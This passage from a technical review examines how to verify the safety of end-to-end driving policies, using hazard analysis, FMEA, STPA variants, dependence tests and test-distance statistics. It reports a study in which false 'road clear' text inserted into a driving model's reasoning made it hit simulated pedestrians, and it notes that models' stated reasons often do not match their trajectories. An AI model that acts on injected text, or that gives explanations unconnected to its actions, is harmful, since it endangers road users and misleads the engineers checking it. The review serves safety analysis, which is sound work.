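Gagvani and colleagues tested dependence on named objects in a planner of their own. It uses one front camera and receives the car's past motion and intended route only through a single vector, which it then uses to collect information from the image. To see what the planner's features responded to, they combined 9,000 images with three routes and two motion histories. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its combination with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. The remaining two-thirds came from the route and the car's motion. These shares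 depend on the routes and motion histories chosen, but the features clearly contain much more than perception.

The autoencoder's clusters also recovered the intended route with 98.3% accuracy. This is weak evidence of scene understanding, because the planner receives the route as an input.

They then edited images to turn a green light red, add a stop sign or add a pedestrian, and noted which features changed. Separately, they increased each of these features by hand and measured the effect on braking. The two results had the same sign in 61% of cases, against 50% expected by chance, and their correlation was only 0.172. A feature that responds to a red light therefore does not necessarily make this planner brake. Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect edits may have affected the results, and all their tests were open-loop.

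### Written reasons

A vision-language-action model can produce text such as "slow down for the pedestrian" before it produces a trajectory. Wang and colleagues describe such reasoning as a safety guardrail. The text is easy to check against the scene, but the trajectory generator usually also receives image information, so it may not need the text.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. They had each model write its reasons for a recorded scene, then changed the text and computed a new trajectory from the same images. They subtracted the change caused by a paraphrase with the same meaning from the average change in the trajectory. The table gives the result as a percentage of the change caused by blanking the cameras.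 The figures for ORION come from a different dataset.

| Change to the text | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 26% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Replaced with meaningless filler | 17% | 8% | 1% | 3% |
| Decision rewritten to a different one | 10% | −1% | 15% | 19% |
| Decision negated | 1% | 4% | 3% | 18% |
| Decision taken from another scene | 4% | 1% | 2% | 14% |

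AutoVLA and ORION reacted more when the text was removed than when its meaning changed. Alpamayo-1.5 reacted to the meaning under all three kinds of edit. Manalu and colleagues still describe the link between reasoning and action as weak, but they measure it against the effect of blanking the cameras, which is an extreme comparison. Rewriting the decision moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory by about 2.1 metres, which could make the vehicle stop beyond a line instead of before it.

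Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, reached a stronger conclusion about the same model. They inserted text about a pedestrian or a car while the model drove on an empty road in CARLA. After 5.9 seconds, Alpamayo-1.5 had travelled 14.9 metres less than normal with the pedestrian text and 20.1 metres less with the car text. As a control, replacing the model's text with an identical copy did not change the planned trajectories. The Alpamayo models were trained on real images, and Nguyen and colleagues caution that the unfamiliar simulated images probably made the text more influential than it would be on the road.

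ORION gave a very different result, even though it was trained in CARLA. Text that the model had originally written before braking shortened its planned path by an average of 0.437 metres. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 metres, and the single word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.846 metres. The text affected the trajectory, but apparently not through its meaning. An engineer who had only deleted the text would have measured a change in the path and could have wrongly concluded that ORION's planning depended on the content of its stated reasons.

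### When reasons and actions agree

Checking whether the text matches the trajectory is simpler than editing the text, but it can give the wrong answer about whether the text affects the driving. In the CARLA tests, ORION's text and actions were consistent at least 74% of the time at every distance, while agreement for Alpamayo-1.5 fell as low as 13% in one situation. Yet the meaning of the text influenced only Alpamayo's driving. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that ORION's text and trajectory respond separately to the same images.

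For scenes where a model's text mentioned a move to the left or right, Manalu and colleagues checked whether its trajectory ended on that side. AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 scenes and Alpamayo-1.5's in 71 of 155, slightly worse than chance. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which may determine both its text and its trajectory and so explain much of the agreement. Alpamayo's low figure may be partly due to the measure, because a car that moves slightly left within its lane on a right-hand bend can still end on the right.

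The text may therefore influence Alpamayo-1.5's speed more than its direction. This would reconcile the two studies, since Nguyen and colleagues tested only braking and acceleration.

It is also unclear why Alpamayo-1.5 depends on its text more than Alpamayo-R1 does. Nguyen and colleagues credit additional reinforcement learning that rewarded agreement between text and action. But they also report that Alpamayo-1.5 has a stronger language backbone and more training data, whereas Manalu and colleagues describe the two models as differing only in their final training. According to Nguyen and colleagues, NVIDIA has reported its own measurements of agreement without publishing the method.

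Removing an object from the images tests whether the text reflects the scene. In more than 400 cases across three models, Manalu and colleagues erased the object cited in the model's stated reason. The new text never implied that the erased object was still there, but the trajectory did not always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, while the trajectory stayed about the same.

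Dependence on the text also creates a hazard. Nguyen and colleagues placed an obstacle in the simulated road and repeatedly inserted text to tell Alpamayo-1.5 that the road was clear. The car always stopped without the false text. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It still stopped for a stationary car every time. There were very few trials, but they show that text engineers can use for diagnosis can also cause driving errors.

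### Comparing the substitute with the trajectory

An analyst who has both a substitute and a trajectory can encounter four combinations of the two. In the table, the substitute indicates the colour of a traffic light that is red, and stopping is the only safe action.

| Reported colour | What the car does | If the trajectory depends on the reported colour | If nobody has shown that it does |
|---|---|---|---|
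| Red | Stops | The policy probably stopped for the light | It may have stopped for a car ahead |
| Red | Drives through | The fault probably lies in planning | The planner may never have used the colour |
| Green | Stops | Other information made up for the error | The substitute alone may be wrong |
| Green | Drives through | The wrong colour probably caused the violation | The two errors may be unrelated |

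A correct report and a safe stop are the least informative combination. The analyst can record that the policy passed, but cannot conclude that it will pass at the next junction. Even if the trajectory normally depends on the light's colour, a car ahead may have been enough to cause the stop in this scene.

If the report is correct and the car drives through, the camera is probably not at fault. To choose a remedy, the developer needs to know whether the planner received the information but decided badly, or never used it. A dependence test on the same scene can help separate these explanations.

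If a policy misreports a traffic light's colour but plans a safe trajectory, the result deserves more attention than an ordinary pass. If the trajectory depends on the reported colour, something else in the scene, such as a car ahead, made it safe, and the analyst should repeat the scene without it. The policy may detect the light and the car ahead through the same camera, so the analyst can't assume that the two detections fail independently. If the trajectory doesn't depend on the report, the error may be harmless. ORION's text gave the wrong colour for 46% of the nearby red lights it mentioned, but its planner may misperceive red lights at a different rate.

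Before treating a wrong report as the cause of dangerous behaviour, the analyst should correct the report and see whether the behaviour improves. Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test on Alpamayo-1.5, which got stuck on an empty suburban road in all four attempts while its text mentioned speed bumps and animals that weren't there. When its text instead contained a command to accelerate, it completed the route every time. The text therefore contributed to the problem, but the command might also have overridden some other reason for stopping. Removing only the imaginary obstacles from the text would have been a cleaner test.

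In all four cases, the analyst judges from the trajectory whether the policy committed a violation or behaved hazardously, regardless of whether the substitute for the perception output was correct.

### Should designers keep the interfaces?

The main argument for fixed interfaces, made by Ullrich and colleagues, is that engineers can assure each module independently. A planner that receives only a readable description of the scene has a further advantage for SOTIF, because r is empty and every trajectory depends on that description alone. If the description is correct and the trajectory is dangerous, the fault lies in the planner.

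Opponents, including Guan and colleagues, reply that the planner loses whatever the description leaves out. To illustrate how hard it is to understand a scene, Ullrich and colleagues compare a motorway with a street where school has just finished and a bus is waiting. Their example also supports this objection. A map of free space can look much the same for both, even though children might run out between parked cars on the street. A planner that receives only this map has no basis for slowing down there. Developers could add schools and buses to the interface, but they would have to anticipate every such detail.

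The performance lost by forcing a policy to have a perception interface is harder to estimate. Gagvani and colleagues' planner has no labelled intermediate outputs apart from a depth estimate used in training. Its average open-loop error was 1.40 metres, compared with 1.48 to 1.50 metres for three other planners. This shows that a policy can compete without a perception interface, but the planners differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show that adding one would have made the policy worse. A fair comparison would train the same policy with and without the interface and test both in closed loop.

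Developers could give the planner a few easily labelled, safety-critical facts, such as the colour of a traffic light, through a readable interface, and let the planner use learned features for everything else. The planner could still infer the colour from those features, for example from the movement of other cars, so developers would have to change the reported colour at an empty junction and check that the car responds.

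## Hazard analysis extended into the model and its training

Engineers can begin hazard analysis before the network is trained because they need only a description of the system, whereas editing images or scoring activations requires a trained policy. They work out what could go wrong, why it could happen and what would prevent it. Conrad and Schildbach found triggering conditions for a motorway planner this way, but they had a written specification. Learned policies lack one, and several research groups have tried to make up for this by analysing the network's structure and training process.

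### Fault trees, FMEA and STPA

Fault tree analysis starts with an unwanted event and works backward to its causes. In ISO's road-sign example, the event at the top of the tree is needless braking on a motorway. An OR gate below it shows that this can happen either because the driving software requests braking or because the brakes act without a request. An AND gate would require all the causes to occur together. Thomas (2024) notes in *STPA Introduction* that every event in this kind of model must be true or false and that the model can't contain loops. Driving fits such a model poorly because a trajectory can be slightly or badly wrong, and each braking command changes what the cameras record next.

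Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works forward from each component. Engineers apply guidewords such as "missing value" or "incorrect value" to the component's output and trace the effects. They then score severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D) from 1 to 10, where a high detection score means that the failure is hard to detect. The product is the risk priority number,

RPN = S × O × D,

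and engineers normally deal with the highest numbers first.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats an accident as a loss of control that can happen even if no component fails. Thomas illustrates this with the Mars Polar Lander. When the lander deployed its legs during descent, the footpad sensors registered the vibration. The computer treated their signal as a touchdown and shut down the engines, and the lander fell to the surface. Every component had worked as designed, as in the accidents that ISO 21448 covers.

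The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the analysis into four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, and with what feedback.
3. Find the unsafe control actions. An action can be missing when needed, present when dangerous, badly timed, or too short or too long.
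4. Work out scenarios that explain why each unsafe action could occur.

Engineers then derive safety requirements from the results, which some papers count as a fifth step.

For the road sign, an unsafe control action is "the policy commands hard braking when the lane ahead is clear". To explain it, an engineer examines the two parts of the controller defined in STPA. The process model is the controller's stored estimate of the situation, and the control algorithm chooses an action based on that estimate. The lander's process model wrongly recorded a landing that had not happened. In a modular car, a phantom vehicle in the object list would also be a process model error, while needless braking with a correct list would point to the control algorithm. A monolithic policy has both parts in the same weights, so the engineer can write down both explanations but can't tell from the diagram which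 one applies.

A monolithic policy is therefore a single node in the fault tree, a single component in the FMEA and a single controller in STPA. The engineer can still list hazards and unsafe actions at vehicle level, but cannot use these methods to trace their causes inside the policy.

### UniSTPA's five stages

*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extends STPA to cover the policy's development and its internal modules. The paper applies the method to a Level 3 motorway function with cameras and lidar.

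The analysis starts with four losses: injury, damage to the car, traffic violations or disruption, and loss of users' trust. Six hazards can lead to these losses. The car may leave its correct lane position, come too close to other road users, follow an unreasonable trajectory, drive outside its ODD, respond wrongly to traffic signals, or fail to hand over control safely when the system degrades.

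The control structure covers five stages. During information gathering, developers choose the roads, traffic and lighting that the training will include. During data preparation, they collect and combine sensor and map data. In closed-loop training, the policy acts in a simulated environment and learns from the results. In verification, an evaluator scores its trajectories and a validator rejects those that fail the safety criteria. In deployment, the policy drives the car in the usual control loop. The diagram also divides the policy into perception, navigation, and prediction and planning.

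Developers appear in this structure as controllers, so a decision about what to include in the training data counts as a control action. Kou and colleagues list 14 unsafe control actions, which they describe as a representative selection:

| Stage | Actions listed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | 2 | Leaving out weaving traffic at slip roads, or the sudden change of light at tunnel entrances |
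| Data preparation | 3 | Too little data from bad weather at high speed |
| Closed-loop training | 4 | Poor detection of small obstacles, or favouring fast cruising over safe merging |
| Verification | 2 | A validator that misses conflicts in dense traffic |
| Deployment | 3 | No takeover request when the car leaves its ODD |

Eleven of the 14 arise before deployment. Kou and colleagues argue that an STPA confined to operation would have missed most of the list. This is true almost by definition, because analysts can't find training errors using a diagram that omits training. But ordinary STPA can also cover development. The *STPA Handbook* includes development processes among the ways to control safety, and *From Silos to Systems* (2024) had already adapted the method to the development of AI systems in general. UniSTPA adds the details for a driving policy.

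### From a missed obstacle to a requirement

One of the 14 actions is training a perception module that doesn't reliably detect small obstacles, such as debris or lost cargo. Kou and colleagues link this action to the hazards of wrong lane position and insufficient distance, and through them to injury and damage. They give three possible causes. The training data may contain too few small obstacles, people may have labelled them badly, or the network's architecture may extract too little information from small moving targets. They require a dedicated dataset with labelling standards for the first two causes, and a network that extracts features at several scales for the third.

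This chain contains most of what a clause 7 entry needs. A small object on a fast road is a potential triggering condition, the missed detection is an output insufficiency, and the causes of the missed detection are potential functional insufficiencies. A reviewer can trace the requirement to collect images of debris back to an injury.

Two of the links are weak, however. The distance hazard covers only other road users, which excludes a lost exhaust pipe. A collision with debris therefore doesn't follow directly from any of the six hazards, even though the losses include damage from static obstacles. A sample hazard in the *STPA Handbook* covers "terrain and other obstacles", and Kou and colleagues could easily use similar wording to close the gap.

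The requirements also lack numbers, and adding some can change the remedy. At 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 18 + 109 = 127 metres to stop. At that distance, an object 15 centimetres high spans about 0.07 degrees, or about two pixels if the camera resolves 30 pixels per degree. More training images are unlikely to help the network much in detecting an object that small, so the developer may need a higher-resolution camera or a lower maximum speed. Neither appears among the requirements for this action, because all three causes concern the data, the labels or the network.

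### How much of UniSTPA applies to a monolithic policy

Kou and colleagues restrict their study to modular end-to-end policies, and the debris example depends on a perception module. For a monolithic policy, an engineer could reword the action as "training the policy on too few encounters with small obstacles". The first cause would still apply. The second cause would change, because a policy that imitates drivers may need no object labels. The engineer would instead ask whether the recorded drivers braked or steered around debris. The third cause would be harder to confirm, because there is no detection score that a better architecture could improve.

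Of the 14 actions, only three concern a module inside the policy. A fourth, the handling of conflicting sensor data, takes place before the policy in this design but might take place inside a monolithic one. The other ten concern the choice of scenes, the data, the training objective, the checks or the deployed vehicle, all of which an engineer can examine without a perception output. Most of the development analysis therefore carries over to a monolithic policy, but the module analysis doesn't. The monitoring system that Kou and colleagues propose also carries over only in part. It checks the car's motion, perception and trajectory, but a monolithic policy provides no perception output to check.

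Kou and colleagues report no measured comparison between UniSTPA and STPA, so it is hard to say how much UniSTPA improves on STPA. They rate five methods in words, with STPA "moderate" and UniSTPA "strong" for learning-based systems. They conclude that their case study validates the method's effectiveness, but the study includes no driving tests and no second team of analysts. A fair comparison would have one team use STPA and another use UniSTPA on the same policy for the same number of days, then count how many of each team's candidate conditions made the car misbehave.

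### DeepSTPA and the layers of a braking controller

DeepSTPA, an earlier method, analyses the internals of the network without relying on named modules. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced it after surveying 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning. Only two of those papers modelled development as well as operation, and none analysed the internals of a component. DeepSTPA covers development, operation and component internals, and its main example is a learned controller for emergency braking.

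The controller is a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each action and selects the action with the highest estimate. Ordinary STPA can identify the unsafe action "the controller does not provide the correct signal". Qi and colleagues trace this to two possible problems inside the network.

The first is in a convolutional layer, which slides a small window across its input. If the window is too large or moves too far at each step, the layer may lose detail. An 8-pixel window that moves 4 pixels at a time has (84 − 8) / 4 + 1 = 20 positions along an 84-pixel row, and an obstacle 3 pixels wide affects only two or three of them.

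The second is a wrong estimate of reward. If braking is worth 10 and coasting 8, but the network estimates braking at 7 and coasting at 8, the car coasts. Qi and colleagues list four possible causes of such errors, including poor generalisation and rewards that are too rare during training. They also trace problems to the developers, who may have designed an incomplete reward function or chosen unsuitable training settings.

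An engineer could draw a similar diagram of the layers in a monolithic policy, but a layer has no assigned driving task, so the engineer can't write a safety requirement for it as they could for a pedestrian detector. The analysis then tends to produce general advice about machine learning. For example, Qi and colleagues recommend correcting wrong reward estimates with methods such as experience replay, in which the network trains repeatedly on stored experiences. Experience replay is already standard in deep Q-learning, so this requirement probably wouldn't change much. Qi and colleagues compare DeepSTPA with STPA only qualitatively, and rate DeepSTPA as slower and more complex. Kou and colleagues' comparison of UniSTPA with STPA is also only qualitative.

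### Dividing the task instead of the network

Engineers can also leave the network whole and divide its task into phases. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) does this for a drone whose policy learned to fly directly from sensor data. It splits the drone's mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing, then identifies unsafe actions in each phase. For a motorway policy, the phases could be joining, following, changing lanes and leaving.

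Because the policy has no inner control structure to analyse, the study uses experiments to look for causes. In calm air, the drone got past a tree in every flight. Its success rate fell to 95% in a wind of 4.5 m/s, 55% at 9 m/s and 40% at 18 m/s. Unlike UniSTPA and DeepSTPA, the analysis therefore produced a measured triggering condition, wind.

Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 m/s if the obstacles resemble those in training. This seems too generous. If they flew 20 times at each wind speed, as in the baseline test, a 95% success rate means one failure, which is compatible with a true failure rate of around 20%. Even in calm air, the drone came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres, and their analysis lists coming too close as a hazard. In response, they added wind to the training but did not report the results.

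### HySAFE-AI and the latent denoiser

HySAFE-AI, by Pitale and colleagues at NVIDIA, adapts FMEA and fault trees to end-to-end models. It requires engineers to know the model's architecture, even if they can't interpret its activations. The engineers apply the usual FMEA guidewords to each part and translate the results into failure modes typical of AI. For example, "incorrect value" becomes a hallucination, such as a phantom pedestrian.

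For the case study, Pitale and colleagues assembled a reference architecture from two published generative models, GAIA-2 and GenAD. An encoder compresses camera images into a latent representation. A latent denoiser turns noisy versions of such representations into predictions of how the scene will develop. A decoder converts the predictions into video, and a small planner computes the trajectory from the network's features.

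| Guideword | Failure mode | Example on the road | RPN before | RPN after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect value | Hallucination due to quantisation | A phantom pedestrian crossing the motorway | 252 | 63 |
| Incorrect value or timing | Faulty reasoning about time | Wrong predictions of traffic in a snowstorm | 252 | 63 |
| Missing value | Outdated training data | E-scooters that the model has not learned about | 216 | 54 |
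| Incorrect value | Hallucination in the latent denoiser | An imaginary obstacle | 162 | 54 |
| Value too high or too low | Trajectory beyond physical limits | A 90-degree turn at motorway speed | 150 | 50 |

The top row concerns quantisation, which stores numbers less precisely so that a large model can run on a car's computer. With four bits, an activation between 0 and 8 can take only 16 values, about 0.53 apart. An activation of 0.2 is rounded down to 0, while 0.3 is rounded up to 0.53. If these activations represented weak evidence of a pedestrian, rounding down could cause the model to miss a real pedestrian, and rounding up could contribute to a false detection.

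Pitale and colleagues give this failure a severity of 9 because a phantom pedestrian may cause emergency braking. Occurrence is 7 because unfamiliar inputs are common, and detection is 4 because the phantom may look plausible, so the product is 9 × 7 × 4 = 252. They add a monitor that estimates the policy's uncertainty and is calibrated for quantised models. This lowers the detection score to 1 and the product to 63.

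The scores behind the fall in risk from 252 to 63 are all expert judgements, not measurements. If other experts scored each factor one point lower or higher, the original product could range from 8 × 6 × 3 = 144 to 10 × 8 × 5 = 400. Every other row in the table falls within that range, so the ranking isn't robust.

Only the detection score changes, so according to the worksheet the model hallucinates as often as before, with equally severe consequences, but the monitor now catches nearly every case. Pitale and colleagues lower detection to 1, the best possible score, in all eight rows of their full worksheet. For outdated training data, however, the remedy is to keep adding new examples, which should make the failure rarer and so lower the occurrence score instead. A detection score of 1 is also optimistic for a monitor that relies partly on detecting unfamiliar inputs, because unusual activations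 predicted failures poorly in Advani and colleagues' study of VAD.

Standard practice in the car industry already guards against some of these problems. AIAG (2019), an American industry association, announced a new FMEA handbook with its German counterpart, the VDA. The handbook replaces the risk priority number with an "action priority", which considers severity, occurrence and detection individually as well as in combination. VDA QMC's *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023) describes a step in which teams document their actions and confirm that they were effective. HySAFE-AI still uses the risk priority number, and its lower scores have not been confirmed in this way.

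The fault tree has a similar weakness. Pitale and colleagues add the monitor and a separate safety evaluator, so that a hallucination becomes dangerous only if these checks also fail. Suppose the policy hallucinates in 1 of every 10,000 segments of driving and the checks miss 10% of hallucinations. The rate of missed hallucinations is then 1 in 100,000 segments. But if the hallucinations look so realistic that the checks miss 80% of them, the rate is 1 in 12,500, hardly better than with no checks. The safety evaluator can reject a 90-degree turn at motorway speed because the car can't physically make it, but it may well accept braking for a phantom pedestrian, which is physically possible.

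The reference architecture also limits how far the results apply to other policies. This row wouldn't apply to the many policies that have no latent denoiser. Even in the reference model, a phantom pedestrian in the decoded video wouldn't prove that the pedestrian affected the trajectory, because the planner uses the network's features, not the video.

### Candidate conditions and missing data

The most useful results of these methods are candidate triggering conditions and gaps in the training data. UniSTPA's list includes tunnel entrances, weaving traffic, and temporary speed limits at roadworks that are missing from the map. HySAFE-AI adds new types of road user. A developer can act on all of these without a perception output, by creating test scenarios or checking how often the conditions appear in the training set.

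The same approach can produce results directly in the standard's terms. *AV-SLAF* (Lyu, Kou and colleagues, 2025) combines STPA with cause trees and reports 84 pairs, each consisting of a performance limitation and a triggering condition, for automated port vehicles. Abbaspour and colleagues propose assigning each cause at the end of a tree to a class of scenarios with its own validation target, such as a required level of statistical confidence.

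*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that STPA generates many scenarios and that it is hard to decide which to deal with first. The *STPA Handbook* suggests ranking results by the losses they lead to. This is safer than ranking them by guesses about how often a latent denoiser hallucinates, because people can judge the severity of a crash without knowing anything about the network.

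Developers can also set priorities by measuring failures. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) allocates the largest share of new training data to the conditions in which a driving model fails most often. Measured failures are better evidence of a data gap than an analyst's opinion, but they cover only conditions that the tests already include. An analyst may think of a condition, such as tunnel entrances, before anyone has tested it.

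### Can a worksheet show that a latent failure exists?

The analysts filled in the worksheet from the architecture and their general knowledge of such models. Its row about hallucinations in the latent denoiser could therefore be identical for a network that hallucinates and one that doesn't, and nothing else in the worksheet would distinguish them. An assessor can fairly say that the row provides no evidence about the network in the car. In ISO 21448's terms, the insufficiency is only potential, and so is any triggering condition linked to it.

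The reply is that the worksheet directs the tests. The *STPA Handbook* lists test cases and test plans among the uses of its scenarios, and an engineer who can run only a few thousand simulations needs some reason to choose one scene over another. How convincing this is depends on whether a test could prove the entry wrong:

| Entry | Possible test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
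| Too few small obstacles in the training data (UniSTPA) | Count the examples, then compare drives with and without debris | Plenty of examples, and a car that reliably avoids debris |
| A convolutional window that moves too far (DeepSTPA) | Retrain with smaller steps and repeat approaches to narrow obstacles | As many late or missing braking commands as before |
| Hallucination due to quantisation (HySAFE-AI) | Run the full-precision and quantised versions on the same scenes | No additional needless braking in the quantised version |
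| Hallucination in the latent denoiser (HySAFE-AI) | Look for needless braking on empty roads | None that is specific to the denoiser |

In the first three rows, engineers can change the suspected cause and see whether the driving changes. Quantisation is especially easy to test this way because they can switch it off without retraining the policy. If only the quantised version brakes in a scene, that scene is a strong candidate for a triggering condition. Without the worksheet, engineers might not have thought to compare the two versions.

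The assessor's criticism still applies to the last row. Needless braking on an empty road could come from the denoiser, the planner or the training examples, and if the engineers don't observe it, they might just not have found the right road. To make the entry testable, they would need a way to alter the denoiser's output without changing the rest of the network. Until they have one, they can record needless braking as a vehicle-level finding, with the conditions in which it occurs, and list the denoiser only as one possible cause.

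## Unknown triggering conditions, retraining and field data

A hazard analysis can contain only conditions that somebody has thought of. For the others, the developer relies on the argument about residual risk in clause 11 of ISO 21448. This argument needs two figures. The *acceptance criterion* is the tolerable level of risk, for example a maximum number of collisions per kilometre. The *validation target* is the test result the developer needs to claim that the vehicle meets the criterion, for example a distance driven without needless emergency braking.

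Finding conditions one at a time reduces the risk only slowly if there are many rare ones. For example, if 1,000 unknown conditions each make a car brake dangerously once in 10 million kilometres, together they cause dangerous braking once every 10,000 kilometres. A test fleet that drives a million kilometres would meet about 95 of them. Even if engineers fixed all 95, the other 905 would still cause dangerous braking about once every 11,000 kilometres.

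### From acceptable risk to a test distance

In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske and colleagues turn the standard's argument into a general model. The developer selects one hazardous behaviour, chooses a benchmark for it, derives the acceptance criterion from the benchmark, converts the criterion into a validation target, and tests the vehicle against that target. The benchmark depends on why the developer considers a risk acceptable, for example because the function prevents more harm than it causes, or because it is at least as safe as comparable systems already on the road.

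In the standard's emergency-braking example, 95% confidence takes about three times the benchmark distance without a false intervention. For any level of confidence, the distance is

τ = −ln(α) / r,

where r is the highest acceptable rate per kilometre and α is the highest acceptable probability that a system worse than r passes by luck.

If the benchmark is one rear-end collision every 2 million kilometres, the fleet has to drive 6 million kilometres at 95% confidence (α = 0.05). At 67%, the level that ISO uses, it has to drive 2.2 million, and at 99%, 9.2 million. (Betschinske and colleagues give the ratio of the last two as 4.6, but their formula gives about 4.2.)

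This calculation treats every needless braking as a collision. The developer can correct it by estimating how often braking leads to harm:

r(braking) = r(collision) / (P(exposed) · P(uncontrolled) · P(severe)).

If another car is following closely in 20% of needless braking events, its driver fails to avoid a collision in 10% of those, and half of the collisions are severe enough to count, only 1% of the events cause relevant harm. The acceptable rate of needless braking therefore rises to one per 20,000 kilometres, and the test distance falls to 60,000 kilometres. However, the automated system can affect these estimates, for example if it brakes needlessly mostly in dense traffic.

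A good system can easily fail the test, because a single needless braking is enough to fail it. The developer can't then drive further to make up for the failure, because every extension gives a bad system another chance to pass. A system twice as safe as required has only a 22% chance of passing, and it would have to be about 58 times as safe to have a 95% chance.

The formula assumes that events are independent, that they occur at a constant rate, and that the test routes represent later driving. Independence is doubtful when a whole fleet runs the same software, since one dust storm could affect fifty cars in a day. If needless braking events came in groups of ten, a system exactly at the acceptable limit would pass the 95% test 74% of the time instead of 5%.

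### Which assumptions need perception and planning separated?

None of these assumptions concerns the inside of the vehicle, so the basic calculation also works for a monolithic policy. The separation matters mainly when the developer tries to shorten the test. Betschinske and colleagues assess how much knowledge of the system's interior each method requires, and their analysis suggests the following for a monolithic policy:

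| Way to shorten the test | Use with a monolithic policy |
|---|---|
| Estimate how often needless braking causes harm | Possible, because the estimates concern traffic and other drivers |
| Measure a frequent precursor of the hazardous behaviour | Possible for an external precursor, such as an object on the road, but not for a false collision prediction inside the software |
| Claim credit for redundant channels | Possible only with a channel outside the policy |
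| Extrapolate from near misses | Possible with observed distances, but not with internal braking thresholds |
| Replay old recordings through new software | Limited, because the recording no longer matches once the policy chooses a different path |

The method in the second row can greatly reduce the driving needed. If an emergency braking system falsely predicts a collision every 1,000 kilometres and brakes in one of every 50 such cases, it brakes needlessly only once every 50,000 kilometres. Engineers can therefore measure the rate of false predictions long before they have seen much needless braking. A monolithic policy has no collision prediction to count. Replay also suits emergency braking better, because that system rarely acts and the recording stays valid until it does. A policy steers continuously, so the recording stops being valid once the policy's steering departs from what was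 recorded.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) uses an accident model that requires perception to be separate from planning. One parameter is the probability that perception overlooks a hazard. Another is the rate at which the "driving policy", which here means the planner and any safety monitor, responds wrongly to a hazard that perception has detected. With a perfect planner and perception that overlooked 1 in 1,000 hazards, the probability of a serious accident within 9,100 hours was about 0.1%. With perfect perception and a planner failure rate of 10⁻⁵, it was 1.2%.

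Popov and colleagues conclude that safety is very sensitive to the planner's reliability. Much of the difference may come from their assumption in the perception experiment that the car always detected an overlooked hazard after a short delay and could not crash before then. For a monolithic policy, a developer could estimate only the combined failure rate, which wouldn't show whether to improve perception or planning.

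### Why retraining makes the list out of date

A finding such as "light fog is harmless" applies to one set of network weights. Retraining can change every weight, and any weight may affect the plan in any scene. A developer who adds recordings of dust could therefore change how the car behaves at junctions in clear weather. After retraining, engineers have to recheck the conditions they found harmless as well as those they fixed.

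Retraining a detector in a modular system can also change its output on any input. But the planner stays the same, so its earlier tests remain valid. Engineers need to check whether the new detector still provides what those tests assumed, then repeat the integrated tests. With a monolithic policy, engineers have no unchanged part whose test results they could keep.

In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured how much such updates change a learned planner. Their two planners receive lists of objects, so they are not end-to-end policies, but developers retrain them on driving logs in much the same way. Li and colleagues updated each planner on seven groups of scenarios in turn and compared the updated planners with the originally deployed versions in closed-loop simulation.

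In the main runs, a single update of the planner PlanTF changed the pass/fail result in 26–29% of the test scenarios outside the group it had just trained on, but the overall pass rate in those scenarios fell by only 0.6 to 6 percentage points. Across 12 runs, later training turned 116 passes in earlier groups into failures and 117 failures into passes, so a developer who compared only the totals would have seen almost no change.

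Some of this variation comes from chance in training. Two PlanTF versions that differed only in their random seed gave different results in 4 to 13 of 56 scenarios, so a safety finding may not apply even to a second network trained on the same data.

The other planner, Diffusion Planner, originally passed 48 of the 56 scenarios. After one series of updates, it failed 28 of those 48, mostly because of training on a single group labelled "stationary". When Li and colleagues mixed in a few hundred stored examples from each earlier group, the planner failed only one of the 48 and passed two scenarios it had originally failed. None of the 24 main series of updates measurably improved on the deployed version.

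### When the regression check is wrong

Checking a new version on recorded data can miss a serious regression. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, researchers trained AutoVLA, a camera-based model, to handle pedestrians emerging from behind a vehicle. After five rounds, its open-loop collision-avoidance rate had risen from 26% to 58%, and its error on the original driving data had fallen by 13%. But in closed-loop simulation, the model hit the pedestrian in 75% of runs, up from 36%. Two rounds of closed-loop training then reduced the collision rate to 12%.

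Simulator results can also be misleading. For another model, ReCogDrive, closed-loop training halved simulated pedestrian collisions from 9.8% to 4.9%. But on a test track with a real car and a dummy, the number of safe runs fell from four of five to two of five. Five runs are too few to measure the change, but the result is a good reason to include physical tests when checking a new version.

Retraining can improve a policy in one condition and worsen it in a similar one. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) describes how researchers retrained the output layers of a robot navigation policy. The robot could then pass through narrower gaps in two families of obstacles, but in a third it needed a gap of 1.10 metres instead of 0.90.

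Developers can try to limit how much of the system changes during retraining. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026) replaces the perception part of an end-to-end system, leaves the later parts as they were and trains only a small connecting layer. With unchanged sensors, the system achieved a driving score of 96.00 in CARLA, close to the result of retraining everything. Engineers then have fewer changed parts to investigate if the car fails, but the average score doesn't show whether it still passes the scenarios it passed before.

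### What to test again

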